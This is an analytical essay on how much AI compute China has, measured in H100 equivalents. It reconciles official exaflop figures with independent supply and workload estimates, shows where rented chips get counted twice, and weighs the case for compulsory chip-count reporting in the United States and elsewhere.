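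The NDA's figure for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 EFLOPS. A reader pointed it out to ChinaTalk, citing a government speech, and it also appears in the NDA's annual report, which CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises. Dividing by an H100's dense 16-bit speed converts it to chips:

**1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100s**

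The later MIIT figures come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) and 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

| End of | Source of the figure | EFLOPS | H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
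| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 million |
| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The two figures for June 2026 differ by 10%. The higher one comes from a speech by the institute's director, which Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. The director said it was 50.9% above the end of 2025, which matches the NDA's 1,590 exactly. The NDA and MIIT figures may therefore belong to different series, and measuring growth from one to the other could give a result that is off by a tenth.

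### Who counts, and what they count

MIIT's number seems to come from CAICT. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) identifies CAICT as a think tank under the ministry. In a November 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure, CAICT cites itself as the source of the 788 EFLOPS but doesn't explain how it arrived at the number.

The NDA runs a compulsory annual survey, whose official rules (2025) are public. Central state-owned companies, banks, national laboratories and larger data and software companies have to report their computing power by the end of February. Other companies with their own data centres also have to respond, but their form has no question about computing power. There is no evidence that the headline figure comes from this survey, and an annual survey couldn't produce the quarterly figures.

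It would be a poor source anyway, because it asks for a single total covering both AI chips and ordinary processors, without specifying numerical precision. A separate question asks what share of a company's servers are for AI. State-owned companies answer by number of servers, while banks and software companies answer by storage space. Neither share can be used to work out AI computing power. For example, if a company has 90 ordinary servers, each doing 5 trillion operations per second, and 10 servers with eight Ascend 910Bs each, the AI servers make up 10% of its servers but have over 98% of its computing power.

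The definition of a qualifying centre is also loose. A Chinese government glossary defines an intelligent computing centre as infrastructure that provides AI computing from server clusters built on GPUs, FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure for a task) or similar chips. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't exclude old chips. CAICT describes such infrastructure as "public", so it isn't clear how fully the total covers clusters that companies such as ByteDance keep for their own use.

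Two reports, published on the news site Huanqiu and the statistics bureau's website, label the totals as 16-bit, but neither specifies whether the speeds are dense or sparse. If officials used sparse speeds throughout, the end-of-2025 figure would be equivalent to only 0.8 million H100s.

It is also unclear whether all the computing power in the national total has been built. Officials usually announce the total alongside a count of server racks, and describe only the racks as "in use". Some local totals include unfinished sites. For example, CAICT's figure of 62 EFLOPS for Shenzhen in March 2025 covers centres both built and under construction. If the national total is a sum of local reports, it could include some planned capacity.

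Even installed capacity may be little used. CAICT found that use varied widely between centres and said that those built by local governments in particular needed improvement. A national platform monitors 1,129 facilities but can assign work to only 110 EFLOPS, or 7% of the total for the end of 2025. Companies can use their own chips without a government platform, so the other 93% isn't necessarily idle.

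The definitions seem to have changed. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of all kinds by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. Yet MIIT announced 788 EFLOPS for AI in mid-2025. The most likely explanation is that MIIT switched from counting 32-bit speeds to counting 16-bit speeds. The plan's glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Each peaks at about 0.1 EFLOPS on 64-bit numbers, so the comparison works only at 32 bits. An A100 is 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the change of unit could easily account for the difference.

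The regional figures are also inconsistent. China has eight official computing hubs, and CAICT's report puts their AI capacity at about 174 EFLOPS in March 2025, less than a quarter of the national total of 748. By June 2026 the hubs had nearly 90% of the national total of 2,400 EFLOPS. Capacity outside the hubs would then have fallen from about 574 to 240 EFLOPS while the national total tripled. That is hard to believe, so officials probably redrew the hubs' boundaries or measured their capacity in a different unit.

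### Comparison with ChinaTalk's count

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China is close to the official 1.6 million, although ChinaTalk compares chips by their 8-bit speed and the government by their 16-bit speed. Most of the chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so this difference has little effect on the estimates. Converting ChinaTalk's chip counts to 16-bit speeds gives about 1,820 EFLOPS, 14% above the official figure for the end of 2025.

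The similarity between the official figure and ChinaTalk's count is useful evidence about the rough size of China's total. A reader raised the official figure only after ChinaTalk had published, so ChinaTalk probably didn't adjust its count to match. If China had 10 million H100e at home, or only 200,000, both the government and ChinaTalk would have to be badly wrong in the same direction.

The official figure provides much less evidence about the parts of ChinaTalk's estimate than about its total. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's count would be about 1,370 EFLOPS, 14% below the official figure. The official figure is therefore equally consistent with including smuggled chips and with leaving them out. Other errors could also cancel out. Officials may count unfinished centres but miss private clusters, while ChinaTalk includes chips that have failed or aren't yet installed.

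The growth in the official total is harder to reconcile with chip production. The total rose by 802 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025, but Patel and colleagues' figures for Huawei's output imply only about 550 EFLOPS for the whole year. Smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers could explain much of the difference, as could centres that opened earlier but reported late.

Some of the growth was real. China Daily (2026) reports that computing power in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, nearly tripled in 2025, rising by about 100 EFLOPS to over 150 EFLOPS, more than 90% of it for AI. But Guizhou planned to reach only 190 EFLOPS in 2026, which is much slower growth than the national series shows.

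Outside forecasts were also lower. The journalist 谷业凯 reported that IDC and the server maker Inspur expected 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, and the official figure was 53% higher. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives IDC's forecast for 2028 as 2,782 EFLOPS, which the official series had nearly reached by September 2026. Either China built much faster than IDC expected or officials include more in their count than IDC does.

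Tao also cites the 788 EFLOPS alongside an Epoch AI estimate that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI compute, but the two figures are inconsistent. About 10 million H100e were running worldwide in mid-2025, so 788 EFLOPS would be about 8% of the world total. The 15% comes from a list of known clusters that covered only a small part of the world's capacity.

### The "dark compute" claim

A more dramatic claim, that China has "dark" compute thousands of times larger than its listed machines suggest, comes from comparing the official total with the Top500 list of supercomputers. The official total of 1,590 EFLOPS is about 5,300 times the roughly 0.3 EFLOPS that China's machines on the list achieved in total at the end of 2025.

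Much of that ratio comes from comparing peak 16-bit speeds with results from the Top500's 64-bit test, since an H100's peak speed is 15 times higher at 16 bits than at 64. Most of the rest comes from AI clusters that companies don't submit to the list.

The same comparison would also make American compute look "dark". By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States had about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or roughly 14,000 EFLOPS at 16 bits. All 500 machines on the November 2025 list, from every country, totaled less than 20 EFLOPS. American compute was therefore at least 700 times the total for the country's listed supercomputers.

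China's ratio also depends heavily on individual entries. It fell from over 5,000 to under 1,000 when LineShine joined the list in June 2026 with 2.2 EFLOPS, although China's AI capacity was still growing. The government announces the remainder every quarter, so there is little reason to call it "dark".

### Energy reports in Europe and the United States

The European Union collects data from individual sites, but mainly about energy. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power have had to report their electricity and water use, floor area, waste heat and renewable energy each year. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The threshold is low enough to include small AI clusters, since 500 kW can power about 340 H100s at 1,472 W each.

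In the first round, well under half of the data centres that the European Commission expected to report did so. The Commission publishes only combined figures for each country, so outsiders can't look up a particular site.

Nobody can work out the number of AI chips from these totals alone. Operators report server capacity, but they use a benchmark for ordinary servers that doesn't test AI chips. Installed IT power is more useful because it puts an upper limit on the number of chips. A country that reported 500 MW could have at most about 340,000 H100s, or 240,000 B200s, even if all its data centres did nothing but AI. Adding one question about power for AI servers would make the estimate much better.

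The United States has even less official information. Its Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes electricity sales for homes, industry and commercial customers, and it counts most data centres as commercial, along with shops and offices. When the EIA tried to survey data centres as part of its study of commercial buildings, too few responded for the results to be useful. In 2026 it began pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia, with questions about electricity, cooling and servers. Those areas have many of the country's data centres, but surveying them can't provide a national total.

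Compulsory surveys can also face legal challenges. In early 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The industry sued, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

### Governments that count their own chips

Governments know more about chips they pay for. India's government subsidises access to chips that private cloud companies own. By early 2026 it counted about 38,000 chips in the programme and had announced 20,000 more. The first round, in January 2025, included about 12,900 H100s and 1,500 H200s.

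India's total of 38,000 chips mixes fast and slow models from several makers, so it isn't necessarily equal to 38,000 H100e. The conversion would be simple with a count of each model. But the total covers chips that companies have offered to the programme, which may include some they haven't installed yet, and it leaves out Indian clusters outside the programme.

The United Kingdom's public AI machines are easier to convert to H100 equivalents (H100e). In mid-2025 the main ones were Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. Together they amount to about 6,300 H100e. That count is reliable for public research machines, but it is a poor guide to the country's total because it leaves out private ones. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced plans for a single site near London with about 23,000 newer Nvidia chips.

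British figures in exaflops need care, because they use a different unit from China's. The 21 "AI exaflops" advertised for Isambard-AI match its sparse 8-bit speed:

**5,448 × 3,958 × 10¹² ≈ 21.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second**

Isambard-AI has only 5.4 EFLOPS at dense 16-bit speeds. The British government's target of 420 AI exaflops by 2030 would therefore take about 106,000 H100s. Converting the target in the same way as the Chinese figures would give 425,000 H100s.

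### Why the United States has no official total

Private companies own nearly all American AI chips, and no general law makes them report how many they have. Congress has shown more interest in counting China's chips than America's, as in the China AI Power Report Act. But the proposed SCALE Act would limit exports based on a percentage of American compute, which officials would first have to measure.

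The Biden administration came close to requiring reports. An executive order in October 2023 told companies to disclose the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At 8-bit precision, reaching that speed takes about 50,500 H100s, so even full compliance would have covered only the largest clusters. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules were final.

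The strongest argument for compulsory reporting is that the owners already know how much computing power they have. ChinaTalk complains that its analysis "should not have required this much guesswork". Reports would help grid planners and let officials check whether export limits based on American compute make sense. They could also help to find smuggled chips. If buyers abroad had to report too, officials could subtract the chips reported from the chips sold to see how many were missing.

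Companies can reasonably object that a competitor could use detailed reports to work out their plans, and that a leaked list of sites would be useful to spies or saboteurs. These objections apply more to publishing the details than to collecting them. An agency could keep site reports confidential and publish only a national total, as the European Commission does with energy data. CoreWeave has published its own chip counts, so at least some companies find disclosure acceptable.

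Compulsory reports can still be wrong. Smugglers won't file them, and companies can stay below a reporting threshold by dividing their chips among several sites. Officials may instead want to report large numbers, for example where subsidies encourage local governments to build ahead of demand, as Tao describes in China. An agency would need to check the reports by inspecting some sites or comparing the figures with sales records and electricity bills.

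If a government requires reports, it should ask for the number of chips of each model, where they are and whether they are running. Analysts could then convert these counts to any unit of computing power, and officials couldn't change the total by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds.

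## A full estimate for China, checked against workloads

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published the most complete public estimate of China's accessible compute, adding up all four sources:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
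| Sum | 2,842,000 | 1,748,500–4,815,000 |

ChinaTalk's published total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of that is inside China.

ChinaTalk's total should exclude chips that have stopped working and chips in China that foreigners rent, but ChinaTalk subtracts neither. Counting the chips that have stopped working probably matters little. The oldest Nvidia chips in the count (the A100s, A800s and H800s) provide about 217,000 H100e, so losing half of them would lower the total by only 4%. ChinaTalk gives no figure for the chips that foreigners rent.

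The parts also have slightly different dates, from mid-2025 to early 2026, so the total best describes the start of 2026.

### How wide the range should be

The published interval runs almost exactly from the sum of the low ends of the four ranges to the sum of the high ends. Adding the ranges this way is right only if their errors always move together, so that whenever smuggling is at the top of its range, legal purchases, production and rentals are too.

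If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. A rough rule for that case uses the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range:

**distance for the total ≈ √(sum of the squared distances for the parts)**

In thousands of H100e, the interval would extend √(65² + 259² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609 below the central estimate and √(110² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,203 above it. That gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million instead of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling and rentals account for nearly all of the uncertainty on the high side, so better data on legal purchases would hardly narrow the range.

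Some of the errors in these four ranges have a common cause. For example, ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e, and if 2.27 is the better figure, the smuggled and rented totals both fall. Other errors partly offset each other. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwells has less reason to smuggle them, and a chip that never reached China may be in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer. Such errors make the total more certain than independent errors would. Adding the ends of the ranges treats all the errors as perfectly linked, so it gives too wide an interval.

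But the range for rentals is too narrow. If it spanned a factor of seven, as the smuggling range does, the rule for independent errors would give a total of 2.1 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's upper end therefore looks reasonable, but only because two mistakes cancel each other out.

Epoch AI had the opposite problem in its smuggling model. It split 2025 into three periods and drew each period's sales independently, which made the year's total look too certain. Epoch fixed this by adding a shared error that moved all three sales estimates up or down together.

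### Using the newer smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate appeared in the same month and draws on more cases. Replacing ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e with Epoch AI's 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) raises the national total by 7%:

| Smuggling estimate | Total (H100e) | Adding the ends | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 2.84 million | 1.7–4.8 million | 2.2–4.0 million |
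| Epoch AI | 3.05 million | 1.8–5.1 million | 2.4–4.3 million |

The compute inside China rises to about 2.0 million H100e, a third of it smuggled. The choice of rental figure matters more, since using King's 670,000 H100e for rentals would drop the total back to 2.7 million.

Evidence since April could raise or lower the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's list of allegations includes about 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. But Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If every chip were found outside China, removing Megaspeed from the list would cut the estimate based on diversion cases by about 30%, from 610,000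 to 430,000 H100e before simulation.

Grunewald also cites a report in The Information, based on two sources, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is half as many chips as Epoch AI's median for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and it isn't clear how many of these chips are already on the list. For now, 660,000 still seems a fair central figure.

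### Starting from the work instead of the chips

A day after its supply estimate, ChinaTalk published a second one by another writer, who estimated how much compute Chinese AI services need. The two writers compared totals only after they had finished. The second calculation has four steps:

1. Chinese inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Operators need spare chips for busy hours, so only 55% of inference chips are handling requests at a given moment. Dividing by 55% gives 431,000 H100e.
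3. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of China's whole fleet is working at a given moment. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The largest item in the first step is businesses' use of AI models through programming interfaces, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk had to work it out from American data. OpenAI had disclosed that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year, and around 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At those minimums, they used about 290 trillion tokens between them. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour:

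**290 trillion ÷ (0.8 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ 41,000 H100e**

The writer then added estimates for other American providers, based largely on impression, and put Chinese business use at 40% of the American total. ChinaTalk estimates that the result could be between 20,000 and 70,000 H100e.

The assumed speed may be a bigger problem than the 40%. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only 1,000 H100e. At 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, they would need about 15,600. Casual users may get smaller and faster models, but that probably doesn't explain a sixteenfold difference in speed. Huawei's engineers got about 7 million tokens an hour from one Ascend 910C while it was writing answers, and that chip counts as only 0.77 H100e. Ordinary services won't match a carefully tuned test. Still, if business users got 8 million tokens an hour from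 each H100e, the largest item on the list would shrink from 50,000 to 5,000 H100e.

Recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos for Douyin, add 30,000 H100e. Surveillance, military and industrial systems add 45,000, though ChinaTalk is least confident in this number. Each H100e of inference adds 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.20), or about nine, H100e to the final total, so the guess of 45,000 adds about 410,000. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China.

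For training, the starting point is DeepSeek's disclosure that its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. ChinaTalk multiplies this by 1.5, on the theory that Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate their compute. It then estimates the training runs of five large companies, ten smaller laboratories and five state or military groups, with allowances for failed runs, experiments, video models and driving simulations. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 70 times the adjusted figure for V3. ChinaTalk assumes that a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives 2,336 useful hours:

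**298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e**

### Counting idle chips twice

The fourth step doesn't fit ChinaTalk's definition of the 20%, which is the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. To estimate the whole fleet, you would divide the number of chips in use by 20%. But the 558,000 includes many that aren't in use, because the second step added spare inference chips and the third added training chips that sit idle for most of the year.

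The number of working chips is easy to find. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy, and training averages 298 million ÷ 8,760, or about 34,000, over the year. The fleet would then be:

**(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e**

That is half the published result. With the same workloads, a fleet of 2.8 million chips would mean under 10% of them were working, just below ChinaTalk's plausible range of 10% to 30%.

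Dividing 558,000 by 20% would make sense if the 20% were instead the share of China's chips in service, including idle ones. But then the other 80% would be in transit, in storage or in unopened clusters, which seems far too many. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), 60% to 80% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 was already running, depending on the installation delay. At those rates, 558,000 H100e in service would imply a fleet of only 700,000 to 930,000. China also has more old chips than most buyers, so if anything a larger share of its fleet should be installed.

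Rentals make the problem worse. Companies seldom pay for a million H100e of cloud capacity and leave most of it idle. If the 1,026,000 rented H100e were in use 55% of the time, that would equal about 564,000 running constantly, twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese inference and training. So either Chinese companies rent much less than ChinaTalk estimates, or their workloads are much larger than it estimates. Larger workloads seem more likely, because a list of workloads can only include the uses its author thought of, and the speeds used in the estimate are so uncertain. Smaller rentals would also close some of the gap.

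The correction also means that demand no longer supports the rental estimate, because the 1.4 million H100e needed is less than the 1.8 million already inside China.

### What the agreement is worth

Both ChinaTalk estimates came to 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that it might be on the right track. The match is much weaker evidence than it looks, even if the fourth step is correct.

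The 20% utilisation rate came from conversations and commonly quoted figures. Raising it from 10% to 30%, the ends of its range, lowers the workload estimate from 5.6 million to 1.9 million, which covers nearly all of the supply estimate's interval. Almost any supply figure that ChinaTalk considered plausible would therefore have passed the test. The close match was mostly luck, because if the workload estimate were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, on a proportional scale, it would have had about a 1 in 11 chance of landing within 5% of the supply figure.

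ChinaTalk acknowledges this sensitivity but understates it near the low end of the utilisation range. It says each percentage point of utilisation changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, which is the average over the whole range. Going from 10% to 11% changes the total by about 500,000, while going from 29% to 30% changes it by only about 60,000.

After the correction, utilisation of 10% to 30% gives a fleet of 0.9 to 2.7 million H100e. This still makes a national total of 20 million very unlikely, and probably a total of 100,000 as well, but it can't distinguish 1.5 million from 3 million. China's official total, equal to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, has vague definitions but is better evidence for the part of the estimate that covers chips inside China.

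The workload method is even less reliable for forecasting. ChinaTalk calculated that China's fleet would reach about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e by the end of 2026 if inference grew two-, five- or tenfold. China had no way to get that many chips. Without them, inference couldn't grow that much, and the shortage would show up as higher prices or slower services. The forecast also keeps tokens per chip fixed, but Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

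### Why China's share ranges from 5% to 15%

Published estimates of China's share of world AI compute differ by a factor of three, mostly because they measure different things. Two of them rely on other researchers' data, so they aren't independent results. Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures compute by electrical power, and Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses the list of clusters that Pilz and colleagues began. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer figure based on customs and production records.

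| Source | China's share | Date | Unit | Coverage | Includes smuggled chips? | Includes chips rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owners | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | H100e | Chips from five designers, by owner | No | No |
| Europe 2031 | 11.5% | About the end of 2025 | Chips' rated power | The same chips | No | No |
| Epoch AI, imports | About 10% | 2022 to 2026 | Computing power | Chips by location | Probably those that customs recorded | No |
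| Pilz and colleagues | 15% | March 2025 | 16-bit speed | 470 known clusters | If they are in a known cluster | No |
| Visuals for Humans | 10.8% | 2025 | 16-bit speed | 482 known clusters | If they are in a known cluster | No |
| ChinaTalk | 14% | Start of 2026 | H100e | All four sources | Yes | Yes |

Coverage explains nearly all of the gap between the first row and the last. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the world total covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. That leaves out Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Adding the missing pieces one at a time takes China from one end of the published range to the other:

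| Added | H100e | China's total | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.10 million | 1.10 million | 5.5% |
| Other Chinese designers | 0.20 million | 1.30 million | 6.5% |
| Smuggled chips, by Epoch AI's median | 0.66 million | 1.96 million | 9.7% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.99 million | 14.8% |

Counting chips from the other Chinese designers also raises the world total, from 20.0 to 20.2 million. Counting smuggled and rented chips only shifts them from another country's share to China's.

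The third row is close to the 10% that Epoch AI found from customs records. The match would make sense if Chinese customs recorded many of the smuggled servers as ordinary imports, as the trade figures with Malaysia suggest. But the two figures cover different periods, so the match could be a coincidence.

Measuring by power doubles China's share because Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work. If China has 11.5% of the electrical power but 5.3% of the H100e, its chips provide about 43% as much computing power per watt as everyone else's.

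The cluster lists are the least stable. The two tallies in the table use different versions of the same dataset and include almost the same number of clusters, but China's share is 15% in one and 10.8% in the other. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because there was so little information.

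A figure of 15% can therefore mean at least three things: China's share of known clusters in early 2025, its approximate share of all accessible compute at the start of 2026, or the share of power that Europe 2031 projects for it in 2031. These are different quantities, so one figure does not confirm another.

The shares are also going out of date quickly. Suppose that in 2026 Huawei makes the 870,000 H100e that Epoch AI expected and smugglers match their 2025 total of 480,000. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. ServerNews reported in October, citing the South China Morning Post, that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year, so rentals may not have changed much. These figures would bring China to about 4.4 million H100e at the end of 2026, plus whatever smaller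 Chinese designers add.

At the growth rate Epoch AI found, the main sellers would have sold about 53 million H100e by then. China's share of accessible compute would have fallen from 15% to about 8%, even though its total had grown by almost half. Smuggled and rented chips would make up 49% of China's total, which fits Grunewald's judgement in November that they are probably "almost half".

The ServerNews article also includes a forecast of 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. This equals ChinaTalk's total, but it covers only the chips that Chinese companies would rent abroad.

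### Counting rented chips only once

Adding rented chips to China's total is correct as long as someone else's total goes down. Many comparisons skip that step. Suppose that American companies own 16.0 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e, Chinese companies own 2.0 million including smuggled chips, and everyone else owns 2.2 million. Suppose also that Chinese companies rent 1.0 million, all from American owners. (In reality, some of their suppliers are Malaysian or Japanese.)

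| Millions of H100e | Owned | Accessible, counted once | Accessible, counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| China | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Everyone else | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| World | 20.2 | 20.2 | 21.2 |

In the last column, the three shares of the actual world total add up to 105%. The error is easy to miss because each national figure looks right on its own, and people rarely check the sum when a report covers only two countries.

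ChinaTalk comes close to this mistake when it puts its result in context. It gives China more than an eighth of the world's compute, presumes that the United States has some access to nearly all the rest, and adds that Americans could presumably also use part of China's share. Shares based on what users could rent can't add up to 100%, and they leave almost nothing that belongs only to Europe, Japan or the Gulf states.

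Researchers who count by owner avoid double counting by assigning each chip to one company. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) credits clusters to their owner or operator and doesn't count them again for tenants. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft are counted as Microsoft's. A separate Epoch AI series, *AI Chip Users*, covers the compute that developers use. Either series can be used alone, but adding OpenAI's chips from the second to Microsoft's from the first would count many of them twice.

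### The American share

Estimates of the United States' share vary less, from about 70% to 80%, but some of the closest figures measure different things. Epoch AI credits five American hyperscalers with 71% of world compute, which includes chips they run abroad but excludes those of other American owners. It also uses customs records to place 72% in the United States, which includes foreign companies' chips there.

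With xAI and CoreWeave included, American companies owned nearly 80%. The gap between that and the 72% located in the United States suggests that American firms have considerably more compute abroad than foreign firms have in the United States. If both figures applied to the end of 2025, the difference would be about 1.6 million H100e. The lists of known clusters give shares between the two, 75% for Pilz and colleagues and 77.6% for Visuals for Humans, but they miss most of the world's compute.

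The choice of definition affects the ratio between the two countries much more, because moving a million H100e changes the Chinese total a lot but barely changes the American one. The United States had about 15 times as much compute as China at the end of 2025 when counted by ownership, excluding smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers. It had about 7 times as much by location, using the customs figures, and 5 times as much by access, counting the rentals in the example above once.
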